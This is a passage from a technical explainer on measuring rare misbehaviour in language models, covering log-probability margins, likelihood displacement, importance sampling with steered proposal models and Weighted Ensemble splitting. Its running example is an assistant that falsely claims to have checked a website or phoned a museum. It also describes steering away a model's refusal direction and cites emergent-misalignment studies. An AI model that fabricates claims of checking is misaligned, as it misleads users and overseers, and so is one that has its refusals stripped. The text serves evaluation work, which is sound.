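The margin is the bad answer's log-probability minus the good answer's, so it changes when either one does. In Nadaf's four-domain experiments, the good answers' log-probability also rose, by 62 to 84 nats, which was enough to reverse one of his results. He compared a model trained on all four bad domains at once with a model built by adding up the parameter changes from four separate trainings. In the jointly trained model, the bad answers' log-probability was 12.6 nats higher, but the margin was 9.2 nats lower because the good answers' log-probability had risen even more.

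A margin can also rise while both answers become less likely, if the good one falls faster. Conversely, it can improve during training that makes a model less safe. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, documented this in direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers by widening the gap in log-probability between the preferred one and the other. They called it *likelihood displacement* when the gap widens but the preferred answer becomes less likely. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and the tokens that became more likely included "Yes".

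The same thing happened with full responses. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved to answers outside the training pairs, which a margin does not measure. They traced the problem to pairs whose answers have similar internal representations, and removing the most similar pairs from the training data prevented the drop in refusals.

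A developer should therefore report the probabilities of both answers, not just the margin between them. Even then, the two answers usually account for a negligible share of the model's total probability, so these figures don't show how the rest is distributed.

### Comparing scores with free responses

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used a per-token version of the margin alongside freely generated answers. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations to produce three misaligned models. The medical model wrote both an aligned and a misaligned answer to each of 69 prompts. Their margin is the average log-probability per token of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one.

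On the 50 pairs used to develop the method, fine-tuning raised the score by 0.41 to 0.47 nats per token, and the score rose on almost every pair. On ten other pairs, the average rise was about 0.29 in all three models, and the score rose on nine of the ten pairs in each. The models also answered 168 separate prompts freely, eight times each. The judge rated 26.8% of the medical model's responses misaligned, 34.5% of the finance model's and 27.3% of the sports model's.

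Haseeb and Tahir state that the score does not directly estimate generated misalignment, and they report no correlation between the two. A small comparison is possible for nine further prompts, because they published both measures for them:

| Model | Score (nats per token) | Free responses judged misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | −0.009 | 38.9% |
| Finance | 0.013 | 50.7% |
| Sports | −0.022 | 41.7% |

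The finance model is highest on both measures, but the order of the other two models depends on the measure. The researchers then replaced the output of selected attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) with the output of the same heads in the original model. Replacing three heads lowered the scores by 0.057, 0.120 and 0.100. Replacing five, including those three, lowered the misalignment rates by 16, 38 and 31 percentage points. The models rank in the same order by drop in score as by drop in misalignment rate.

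This is mildly encouraging, but two rankings of three models would agree by chance one time in six, and the two interventions were not identical. All three models misbehaved in at least a quarter of their free responses, so the results don't show whether the score would track a change from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

Lettered choices and pivotal tokens have even less support as stand-ins for the behavior. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built EMERGE, a benchmark with four modes of evaluation: free responses graded by judges, lettered choice, full sequences compared by average log-probability, and pivotal tokens. They ran only the free responses, so their results don't show whether the modes agree. But they cite Craig Dickson's earlier finding that measured rates of emergent misalignment depend heavily on the response format.

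The lettered mode sensibly randomizes the order of the options and the assignment of letters separately, so favoring "A" or the first option doesn't improve a model's score. But all three probability-based modes count an item as misaligned only if the bad answer is more likely than the good one. For a rare tendency, this discards the main advantage of using probabilities. If the bad pivotal token's probability rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 while the good token's stayed near 1, the item would count as aligned both times. To detect the change, the developer would have to keep the underlying log-probabilities.

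EMERGE also controls for the possibility that a fine-tuned model gives worse answers because it has become less able. If training damages a model's knowledge, a false statement can become more probable relative to a true one without any new tendency to deceive. Domingues and colleagues tested each model on science questions, school mathematics and following instructions, and flagged any whose average score fell by more than five percentage points while it became more misaligned. For twelve of their thirteen bad training sets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers.

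Of the eight models, Ministral-3-14B had the largest rise in misalignment, but it also lost 6.7 points of capability, which may explain part of that rise. Overall, though, capability explained little. For the four behaviors where a mistake could pass for misalignment, such as deception and hallucination, the bad training sets closed 26% of the average distance between the original rate and 100%, while the controls moved about 2% in the other direction. The two differed in capability by only 1.5 points. The same controls would be useful for teacher-forced scores.

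### A change in one token

Comparing log-probabilities can show that a model has changed, even when the prompt is unrelated to any behavior. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token of output, and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They did this ten times for each of two versions of a model, averaged each token's log-probability within each version, and took the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. To find out how large a difference chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffled the 20 responses into two random groups and recalculated the difference each time.

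In a test on 290 altered versions of five open models, the method had an AUROC of 0.915. AUROC is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so chance would give 0.5. Testing the models on algebra questions gave 0.878, and comparing samples of their text gave 0.670. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning or the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

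It worked less well with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed the parameters about 1/3,000 as much as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a model, and found 37 suspected changes. They could not tell from the data whether a provider had updated the model or the equipment it ran on. In one case the tokens changed but the probabilities did not, probably because the provider had altered the software that turns tokens into text. The developer of the two imagined checkpoints would learn from such an alarm that something had changed, but would learn nothing about false claims of checking.

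Their work also shows that log-probabilities can be noisy. The log-probabilities that GPT-4.1 returned for the letter "x" fluctuated over two weeks, even though the prompt never changed. One cause is that a server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of that batch slightly affects the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different processors.

Random noise averages out over repeated measurements, but a constant difference between two serving systems does not. If one system returns log-probabilities 0.05 nats higher for every token, the difference over a 40-token answer is 2 nats, a large part of the 5-nat rise in the example above. Independent errors of the same size would typically add up to only about 0.3 nats. The developer should run both checkpoints on the same hardware and software at the same numerical precision, and should score one checkpoint twice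 to measure the noise. Nadaf scored both answers of each pair in a single pass and measured changes against a baseline at the same precision. He also checked that appending an answer left the prompt's tokens unchanged, because otherwise the software may score the wrong part of the text.

People outside the developer often cannot obtain log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned log-probabilities, but only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A rare bad token will seldom be among those. Domingues and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for log-probabilities.

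### From the model to the assistant in use

A model's log-probabilities describe sampling at temperature 1 with every token allowed, but many assistants run with other settings. At a temperature of 0.7, a token with a probability of 0.1% and one dominant alternative drops to about 0.005%.

Truncated sampling can remove the token. Top-p sampling, a common version, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least a set threshold, such as 95%, then discards the others and rescales what is left. Suppose an honest opening has a probability of 97% and a bad one 0.1%. With a 95% threshold, the software keeps only the honest opening, so the assistant never uses the bad one. Training could make the bad opening ten times as likely with no effect on users, as long as the honest one stays above 95%.

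The reverse can also happen. If training lowers the honest opening to 94% and raises the bad one to 3%, making it the second most likely, the software will keep both. After rescaling, the probability of sampling the bad opening rises from zero to about 3.1%.

A developer can correct for this by applying the assistant's real sampling settings to the probabilities at each position before summing their logarithms. An answer containing any token that those settings discard then has a probability of exactly zero. Nadaf and Haseeb and Tahir all sampled their free responses at temperature 1 without top-p truncation, so this mismatch does not affect their comparisons.

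Reasoning models create a different difficulty. They write out a train of thought, often hidden from the user, before they answer. The probability of an answer x to a prompt c is then an average over all the reasoning z that could come before it:

p(x | c) = Σ p(z | c) × p(x | c, z), summed over every possible z

Scoring the answer right after the prompt measures the model in a state it may never be in when people use it. The developer should sample many chains of reasoning, score the answer after each one, and average the probabilities, not their logarithms.

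Averaging the probability of a bad answer over sampled reasoning can still miss a rare train of thought. Suppose that in one case out of 1,000 the model's reasoning leads it to pretend that it has checked a fact, and it then opens its answer with "I checked" half the time. After any other reasoning, the chance of that opening is one in a million. The true probability is about 1 in 2,000, but a developer who samples 100 pieces of reasoning has a 90% chance of getting none of the rare kind, and would then estimate the probability at one in a million. Although the score is continuous, the developer still has to sample enough reasoning to find the rare kind.

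### Choosing better texts to score

Scoring many paraphrases of the bad answer shows whether a shift is specific to one wording. If 50 differently worded claims to have checked all gain several nats of log-probability, the shift is unlikely to come from a quirk of one phrase. Paraphrases don't help much with estimating the rate of the behavior. The probabilities of distinct bad answers add up to a lower bound on the rate, but 10,000 wordings, each as likely as the 40-token answer, would total only about 6 × 10⁻¹². The probability of a short opening gives a more useful lower bound when every continuation of it would be bad.

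A paraphrase written by a person may be unlike anything the assistant would produce. Its log-probability could rise because the assistant now assigns more probability to odd phrasing, even if the assistant is no more likely to make the false claim in its own words. Sampling bad answers from related models, such as other checkpoints or versions fine-tuned to misbehave, gives more natural texts. Nadaf used three such models so that his pairs would not reflect only one model's tendencies. Haseeb and Tahir took all of theirs from the medical model, and acknowledge that this may favor that model's style.

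Borrowed answers are also limited by how they were produced. Nadaf's pairs cover only what his judge labeled misaligned, on prompts where the three models misbehaved readily. About a quarter of the prompts concern vulnerable users or medical advice. A new kind of misbehavior might not change any of his margins.

Neutral control texts help separate a change in the behavior from a general change in the model. The developer scores harmless answers of similar length and style, preferably from the same source as the bad ones. If the log-probability of the bad answers rises by 5 nats and that of the harmless ones by 4, the difference is 1 nat, a factor of 2.7 instead of 148. This subtraction assumes that the general change affects both kinds of text equally.

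A control *training* run is a stronger check, where practical. For the two imagined checkpoints, the developer could repeat the further training with honest answers to the same prompts in place of the suspect examples, then score the same texts with the resulting model. If the probability of the false claims of checking rose as much in the control run, the developer would have no reason to blame the suspect examples for the rise.

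## How does importance sampling estimate a rate too small to count?

A fixed bad answer is only one wording among very many, and plain sampling may never produce a bad answer at all. Importance sampling avoids both problems by using a second model that misbehaves often. The developer collects bad answers from this *proposal model*, then corrects for how much less likely the *target model*, the one under study, is to give each of them. The correction factor for a response x to a prompt c is its *importance weight*:

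w(x) = p(x | c) / q(x | c)

where p is the target model's probability and q is the proposal model's.

### From weights to a rate

The per-prompt rate is the sum of the target model's probabilities over all bad responses. With h again as the judge's verdict (1 or 0), the developer can multiply and divide each term by q without changing the sum:

Q(c) = Σ p(x | c) h(x; c) = Σ q(x | c) w(x) h(x; c)

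The last expression is the average of w × h over responses written by the proposal model. To estimate it, the developer samples k responses from that model, adds up the weights of the ones the judge flags, and divides by k. The method requires only that the proposal model have some chance of producing every bad response the target model could produce (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*).

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the later checkpoint's answers to the museum question contains a false claim to have checked, as do 20% of a proposal model's answers. These bad answers have a total probability of 0.0001 under the later checkpoint and 0.2 under the proposal model, so their average weight is 0.0001 / 0.2, or 0.0005. If the developer samples 500 responses from the proposal model, about 100 will be bad. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the correct rate. The developer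 has to divide by all 500 responses, because dividing by the 100 bad ones would only give their average weight.

If every bad answer has the same weight, the estimate varies only with the number of bad answers sampled. That number averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 9, so the standard error is about 9% of the rate. With 500 plain samples from the target model, the developer would find no bad answers about 95% of the time. The rest of the time, the estimate would be at least 1 in 500, twenty times the true rate. Plain sampling would need about 1.25 million responses to reach the same 9% standard error.

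The weights take little compute. The software records the log-probability of each response as the proposal model writes it, then gets the target model's log-probability for the same response by teacher forcing. A weight of 0.0005 means that the target's log-probability is 7.6 nats lower. Only this difference matters, so the weight is the same whether the target and proposal log-probabilities are −40 and −32.4 or −400 and −392.4, and the tiny probability of any exact wording is no longer an obstacle.

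The developer can reuse the same 500 responses for the earlier checkpoint by scoring them with that model. If its rate is 1 in 100,000, the average weight will be 0.00005. Both estimates use the same hundred or so bad answers, so an unusually high or low count changes both by the same proportion and doesn't affect the tenfold ratio between them. Owen describes this reuse and warns that it works badly when the distribution of interest is far from the one that produced the samples.

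### Building the proposal model

The ideal proposal model would give only bad answers, in the same proportions as the target model. Every weight would then equal the rate, so a single response would reveal it. Nobody can build this model without already knowing the rate, but it shows what to aim for, which is a model that gives the same kinds of bad answers as the target far more often.

Angell and colleagues *steer* the target model, changing its activations to push its outputs toward or away from a trait. They wanted to make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. They ran it on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and averaged its activations over each group, at the positions between the end of the request and the start of the response. For each layer and position, the difference between the two averages is a candidate "refusal direction".

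They chose among the candidate directions using 32 more harmful requests and 32 more harmless ones. Removing the right direction should make the model comply with harmful requests while hardly changing its output on harmless ones, and adding it should make the model refuse even harmless requests. The steered model is the target model with part of the chosen direction removed at every layer and token.

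To get examples of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), the researchers used system prompts that asked the model for the trait. They also collected ordinary responses for contrast, and had a judge discard responses that were incoherent or didn't match their prompt. The steering vector is again the difference between the two sets' average activations, this time taken over the response tokens, and the researchers add it to the model's activations instead of removing it. A developer could get a vector for false claims of checking in the same way, by telling the assistant to pretend that it had checked.

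Two adjustments keep the steered model close to the target. The first mixes the two models' probabilities at each token. If 10% of the mixture comes from the target model, every token keeps at least a tenth of its probability under the target, so no single token can multiply the weight by more than ten. The second lets the steered model write the opening and the target model write the rest. Tokens after the switch are sampled from the target model itself, so they don't affect the weight. This suits refusals if the first few words mostly determine whether the model will comply.

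This leaves three main settings to choose: the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. Stronger steering produces more bad answers, but it also moves the model further from the target. Angell and colleagues used the *cross-entropy method*. They generated responses with randomly chosen settings, judged and weighted them, and then scored every combination of settings on a grid by the average of

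w(x) × h(x; c) × log q(x | c)

where q is the probability under the combination being scored. The combination with the highest score wins. Harmless responses drop out because h is zero, and the weights give most influence to the bad answers that the target model is relatively likely to give. The method therefore favors settings that make the target's own bad answers probable. It needs no new responses for each combination, only new log-probabilities. The researchers tuned the settings on a tenth of the harmful requests and used the same settings for all of them.

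If none of the tuning responses is bad, every combination scores zero. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) argues that finding bad responses to tune on can itself be a rare-event problem. This is less of a concern for refusals, where steering works well from the start, than for a behavior that nobody knows how to provoke.

### How well it has worked

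Angell and colleagues estimated the rate of harmful answers to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, for the same five models as in their repeated-sampling experiment. For each request, they drew 1,000 responses from the proposal model and compared the resulting estimate with the brute-force rate from 10,000 plain samples. Most of the estimates were close to the brute-force rates. The researchers report that they could match brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. For all five models, the settings chosen by the cross-entropy method gave smaller errors than the other steering strengths they tried.

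The tests on sycophancy and hallucination used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 leading but harmless questions for each trait. For example, one was about the mating habits of the nonexistent Pacific Tree Octopus. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with sycophancy, the rarer of the two traits.

A saving of 10 to 20 times is far below the 2,500 times in the worked example. Real weights are uneven, and the tests included requests with fairly high rates, for which plain sampling also works. The reference rates are also least reliable for rare behaviors, where the method matters most. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 plain responses often contains no bad answer, and the comparison left out requests with none. Some estimates were far too low for these references to check, such as the rate of 5 in a trillion for harmful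 answers from Phi-4 to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, got worse results when they ran the method as a baseline for their own. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with a budget of 1,024 samples:

| Type of request | Reference rate | Proposal model's rate | Error of the estimate | Typical error of 1,024 plain samples |
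|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 31% | 19% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 129% | 62% |

The last column follows from the reference rates. Plain sampling would probably have done better on all three. The likely reason is that the proposal model gave harmful answers less often than Llama itself on disinformation and hate, and only slightly more often on illegal goods (third column). Importance sampling has no advantage over plain sampling with a proposal like that. The result is better evidence that a proposal is hard to tune on a small budget than that the principle is wrong.

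Yang and colleagues trained their proposal models instead of steering them, adjusting the target model's parameters to make an event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Most of their events were simple, such as a given token appearing somewhere in a short text by the small model GPT-2, because they could calculate accurate reference probabilities for these. None of the events were anything like deception. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, 95% of estimates, each based on 128 responses, were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Training each proposal took another 38,400 responses. For similar accuracy, plain sampling would need about 30 million responses for the most likely of these events and about 3 billion for the least likely.

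### When a few responses carry all the weight

The 9% standard error in the worked example assumed equal weights. Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into a part that depends on how often the proposal model misbehaves and a part that depends on how uneven the weights are. As a fraction of the squared rate, it is

(1/k) × [ (1 − r)/r + V/r ]

where k is the number of responses, r is the share of the proposal model's responses that are bad, and V is the variance of the bad answers' weights divided by the square of their average. With 500 responses and r at 20%, equal weights make V zero and the standard error 9%. If V is 25, the standard error is 51%.

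V tends to grow with the length of the response, because a weight is a product with one factor per token:

w(x) = [p(x₁ | c) / q(x₁ | c)] × [p(x₂ | c, x₁) / q(x₂ | c, x₁)] × …

Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning use the same product when the model that wrote a response differs slightly from the one they are updating. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, work out its variance under a simple assumption, that the logarithms of the factors are independent and normally distributed with variance σ². Over t tokens the variance of the product is

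exp(tσ²) − 1

which grows exponentially with length. It also grows quickly with the distance between the models, because doubling σ has the same effect as making the response four times as long.

A common measure of the damage is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted responses that would be about as informative:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size ranges from 1, when one response has all the weight, to the actual number of responses, when all the weights are equal (*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, 2020). To estimate the rate of a bad behavior, the developer calculates it from the flagged responses only. Suppose there are 100 flagged responses and one has 100 times the weight of each of the others. The effective sample size is then about 4.

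Under the assumption made by Cai and colleagues, 500 weighted responses would be worth the following numbers of equally weighted ones:

| Tokens per response | Factors typically about 10% from 1 (σ = 0.1) | Factors typically about 20% from 1 (σ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 335 | 101 |
| 200 | 68 | less than 1 |
| 1,000 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

An effective sample size calculated from real weights can't be less than 1, so the table's entries below 1 mean that 500 responses are far too few. The factors in real text are not independent, so the table is only a guide to how fast the problem grows. Switching back to the target model helps a lot because it reduces the number of uneven factors. If the steered model writes only the first 20 tokens of a 1,000-token response, there are 20 uneven factors instead of 1,000.

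Cai and colleagues avoid the problem in training by replacing the product with the geometric mean of its factors, which is much more stable. A developer measuring a rate can't do this, because the estimate is correct on average only when it uses the full product.

In an example from outside language modeling, Owen got a much better estimate by changing fewer of the simulated durations. He wanted to estimate the chance that a software project with ten tasks, each of random duration, takes more than 70 days. His first proposal distribution made every task take four times as long on average. Of 10,000 simulated projects, one had 43% of the total weight, and the effective sample size was 4.9. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 simulations, the effective sample size was about 7,470, and the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000,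 with a standard error of about 1% of that.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show how many samples a rare event requires. Under fairly general conditions, the number is roughly

exp(D), where D = the average of log [ p(x | c, bad) / q(x | c) ] over the target model's own bad answers

Here p(x | c, bad) is the target's probability of the response given that the response is bad. In the worked example with equal weights, the ratio is always 5, so exp(D) is also 5, which is the average number of responses needed to get one bad answer from the proposal model. If the proposal model's bad answers were distributed differently from the target's and this raised D by 5 nats, exp(D) would be about 740. The cross-entropy method sensibly chooses the settings with the smallest estimated D. The formula describes how the required number of responses grows,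 but it is not precise enough to determine how many to sample.

### Bad answers that the proposal model almost never gives

Uneven weights at least leave a trace in the data. A worse problem arises when the target model has a way of misbehaving that the proposal model lacks. Suppose the developer made the steering vector from examples in which the assistant claims to have looked at the museum's website. The later checkpoint also sometimes claims to have phoned the museum, and does so ten times as often:

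| | Website claim | Phone claim |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's probability | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Proposal model's probability | 0.2 | 0.000001 |
| Importance weight | 0.0005 | 1,000 |
| Expected number in 500 responses | 100 | 0.0005 |

The true rate of false claims is now 0.0011, but the chance that 500 responses from the proposal model include a phone claim is 1 in 2,000. In nearly every run, the developer will find about 100 website claims and estimate the rate at 0.0001, with a relative standard error of 9% and an effective sample size of about 100. That estimate is one-eleventh of the true rate, and the developer will see no sign of a problem in the data. Plain sampling would have done better, because 500 responses from the target model would have had a 42% chance of including at least one false claim.

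The estimate is still unbiased. In one run out of 2,000, a phone claim appears with its weight of 1,000 and adds 1,000 / 500, or 2, to the estimate, which gives an estimated rate of about 200%. Averaged over a very large number of runs, these rare high estimates offset the low ones, and the mean is 0.0011. This doesn't help a developer who runs the test once, because that run will almost certainly give a low estimate.

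Yang and colleagues call this problem *under-coverage*, and stress that a high effective sample size can't rule it out, because the formula uses only the weights of sampled responses. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate this with a distribution that puts about half its probability on one of N points and spreads the rest evenly over the others. If the proposal samples all N points with equal probability and N is much larger than the sample size, the sample will almost certainly miss the high-probability point. All the weights will then be equal, and the estimated total probability will be about one half instead of 1.

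One check is to average the weights of all the responses, good and bad, which should give 1. An average of one half would clearly indicate a problem. But the phone claims account for only 0.001 of the target model's probability, so missing them would lower the average only to 0.999, and ordinary sampling noise would hide the difference.

Liu and colleagues observed errors of this kind. They used Angell and colleagues' method to estimate how often a small story-writing model produced text above a toxicity threshold, and their estimate was within about 3% of the reference. They then lowered the threshold in steps, so that milder text also counted as toxic, and reused the same samples. The estimates became too low by 20%, 36% and finally 58%, because the proposal model had learned to produce the most toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones.

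In another of their tests, the reported effective sample size was 747, which would suggest an error of about 4%. But the estimates from 40 repeated runs averaged 1.7 in 100,000 with a spread of 3.7 in 100,000, more than twice the average.

Tuning can also cause the problem. Owen applies the cross-entropy method to two random numbers, where the rare event is that at least one exceeds 6. The method ends up making only one of the numbers large and underestimates the probability by about half, because it is tuned only on the rare cases it has already found. Yang and colleagues likewise found that events that could happen in more ways were harder to estimate. For texts that had to contain three given words in a fixed order, their method needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples than plain sampling, compared with up to 196 times fewer when the words could come in any order.

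### What mixing and extra proposals can repair

Owen recommends a *defensive mixture*, in which each response comes from either the target model or the proposal model, chosen at random. A response's weight is its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the mixture. If the target model writes half of the responses, no weight can exceed 2. A phone claim would then add about 0.004 to an estimate from 500 responses, instead of 2. This prevents absurd results, but phone claims are no easier to find than with plain sampling. The target model writes only about 250 of the 500 responses, so 78% of runs would still contain no phone claim. With 5,000 responses, that share would fall to 8%.

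Token-by-token mixing, as Angell and colleagues use it, gives a much weaker guarantee. If the target model has a 10% share of the mixture, each token's factor is at most 10, but the limit on their product over a 40-token response is 10⁴⁰. The method works best when the two models disagree strongly at only one or two tokens, such as the word "phoned".

The developer can do better by building a separate proposal model for each kind of bad answer it already knows about. Suppose one model makes website claims 20% of the time, another makes phone claims 20% of the time, and each writes half of the 500 responses. The developer would get about 50 claims of each kind, with weights of 0.001 for website claims and 0.01 for phone claims. The estimate would be 0.0011, with a standard error of about 12%. Owen mentions an application to electrical grids with about 5,000 ways to fail, and adds that such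 mixtures cover only the failures "that we know of".

Proposal models built in different ways may miss different bad answers. Angell and colleagues mention prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives to steering. If two proposals' estimates differed by much more than their standard errors, the developer would know that at least one had missed something, though agreement would not show that both were complete. Sampling directly from the target model gives a firmer limit. If 3,000 responses contained no bad answers, the rule of three would bound the rate of everything the proposals had missed at about 1 in 1,000, which is still ten times the original estimate of 0.0001.

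### Access, settings and longer outputs

A developer needs the target model's internal parameters to steer it and the log-probability of every token under both models to compute the weights. Outside testers of a commercial model usually have neither. Angell and colleagues hope that later work can build proposal models using only the ability to choose a response's opening words and read the output probabilities.

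The probabilities in a weight must be the ones used to draw the tokens. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with top-p sampling, the probability the software reports can differ from the one it used. Running both models on the same serving system also matters, because a small constant difference per token would build up in the weight. The proposal model should run without top-p truncation, because bad answers that contain a discarded token can never be sampled.

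Reweighting doesn't remove the judge's false positives. In the worked example, an ordinary answer has a typical weight of 1.25, so wrongly flagging one would add 25 times the true rate to the estimate.

Angell and colleagues tested only single responses from models that don't write out their reasoning first, because of limited computing power. They propose an extension to reasoning models in which the proposal model writes both the reasoning z and the answer x, the judge looks only at the answer, and the weight covers both:

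w = p(z, x | c) / q(z, x | c)

This could make it practical to find the rare reasoning that leads to a false claim. But reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, which could make the weights too uneven to give a reliable estimate. Switching back to the target model early would prevent that, but it would help only if steering a short opening could still make a bad answer likely much later.

For conversations with several turns, the proposed method multiplies the weights of all the assistant's responses. Another model would play the user. Its probabilities cancel out of the weights because it writes the user's messages in the same way whichever model is answering. The estimated rate would apply to real users only to the extent that they behave like the simulated one.

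## Which other sampling methods reach rare responses?

Importance sampling can miss any kind of bad response that its proposal model almost never gives. Some other methods sample only from the target model, and one uses a second model in a different way. All of them need something that changes gradually between ordinary responses and bad ones, so that sampling can approach the bad ones in stages.

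### A rare event as a chain of common ones

*Splitting* breaks a rare event into steps that are each fairly likely. Suppose a response has to pass five stages to become bad, and a tenth of the responses that reach each stage pass it. The rate is then 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A researcher samples 1,000 responses, keeps the hundred or so that pass the first stage, samples several continuations of each to get back to 1,000, and repeats this for the remaining stages. The estimated rate is the product of the shares that passed at each of the five stages.

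If all the samples were independent, each share would have a standard error of about 9.5% of its value, and the product about 21%. Reaching that precision takes 5,000 samples, while plain sampling would need about 2.2 million. Real savings are smaller because the 1,000 responses at one stage descend from only a hundred at the stage before, so they resemble each other.

The stages are hard to find because a false claim to have checked a website takes only a few words, and the text before it may look ordinary.

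### Copying the promising openings

Liu and colleagues adapted a form of splitting called *Weighted Ensemble*, which dates from 1996 and was first a tool for simulating how proteins bind to each other. The target model begins many responses to one prompt, and each carries an equal share of a total weight of 1. After every few tokens, the software pauses and reallocates the effort:

1. It sorts the partial responses into groups, ideally so that those in a group are about equally likely to end badly.
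2. It gives each group the same number of places, however much weight the group has.
3. It fills the places by drawing from the group's members at random, in proportion to their weights. Some members get several copies and others disappear.
4. It divides the group's total weight equally among the new members.

The target model then continues all of them. At the end, the estimated rate is the total weight of the bad responses.

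Suppose the later checkpoint starts 1,000 answers to the museum question, each with a weight of 0.001. At the first pause, 990 look ordinary, and in the other ten the assistant has begun to explain how it knows the opening hours. The developer resamples each group to 500 answers and divides the group's total weight equally among them, so each answer now has a weight of 0.00198 in the ordinary group and 0.00002 in the small group. If 1% of the continuations in the small group contain a false claim, the developer can expect about five of them, with a total weight of 0.0001, which is the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 plain samples, there would have been only a 10% chance of seeing even one false claim.

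The estimate is correct on average however the software groups the responses. To see why, let ψ be the chance that a given partial response will end badly, and consider the sum of w × ψ over all the partial responses, where w is the weight. At the start this sum equals the true rate, and at the end it equals the estimate. Letting the target model add tokens leaves ψ unchanged on average, because the tokens come from the model's own probabilities. Copying leaves the sum unchanged on average too. If a group has total weight W and n places, each place gets a weight of W/n and goes to member i with probability wᵢ/W, so the group's expected total is

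n × (W/n) × Σ (wᵢ/W) ψᵢ = Σ wᵢψᵢ

W and n cancel, so neither the grouping nor the number of places can bias the result, as long as the software chooses them using only the text so far.

A poor grouping does make the estimate less precise. One round of copying adds a variance of

Σ W²V/n, summed over the groups

where V is the variance of ψ within a group. If every member of a group has the same chance of ending badly, V is zero and the copying adds no noise. If the software groups at random, a few promising openings sit among many ordinary ones, and which of them survive is a matter of luck. In a group that keeps its size and has equal weights, each member has about a 37% chance of disappearing in each round. In the museum example, a false claim that came from the ordinary group would also have a weight of 0.00198, which would add about twenty times the true rate to the estimate.

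Liu and colleagues first grouped partial responses with similar model activations, then switched to grouping them by the judge's score for the text so far. They did not use the score from the start because it mostly reflects what the text already contains, and early text contains little. This method required no extra training.

### How much Weighted Ensemble saves

In their main test, a small model continued a children's story, and the rare event was a toxic continuation. The reference rate was 1.24 in 100,000. Each method ran 40 times with 14,336 samples per run:

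| Grouping | Average estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with an estimate of zero | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 6% | 0.38 |
| Activations, then score (three versions) | 1.19 to 1.29 | 2.00 to 2.93 | 3% to 9% | 1.0 to 2.2 |

An efficiency of 2.2 means plain sampling would need 2.2 times as many samples for the same precision. That is a modest improvement, and two of the groupings were worse than plain sampling. Importance sampling had an efficiency of about 0.6 in this test, by the same calculation.

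Even for the best version, the standard deviation was 1.6 times the rate, so a single run could be far off. The average over 40 runs was within 4% of the reference, but this was partly luck, since an error of about 25% would have been typical with that much variation. The reference rests on only about 13 toxic stories in a million samples. The method was clearly good at finding examples. Nearly all runs with a good grouping produced some toxic stories, while about 84% of plain runs of the same size would have produced none.

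The tests on Llama-3.1-8B used more realistic content, but the events were less rare. The estimates had standard deviations of about 20% of the reference rate for disinformation and hate, and about 27% for illegal goods. This spread is no smaller than plain sampling's typical error for disinformation and hate, but it is less than half of that error for illegal goods, the rarest of the three. Five runs per category are too few to measure the variation well.

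Weighted Ensemble draws every response from the target model, so its weights remain valid if the developer later changes the definition of a bad response. This is an advantage even when the saving is small. In the test where lowering the toxicity threshold made the importance-sampling estimates inaccurate, the estimates from one activation-based version of Weighted Ensemble stayed within 4% of the reference.

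A developer comparing two checkpoints would need separate runs for each, probably several per checkpoint. Grouping by activations requires access to the model's internals. Grouping by score doesn't, but the tester must still be able to stop a response partway and have the model continue it.

### Rewriting one response many times

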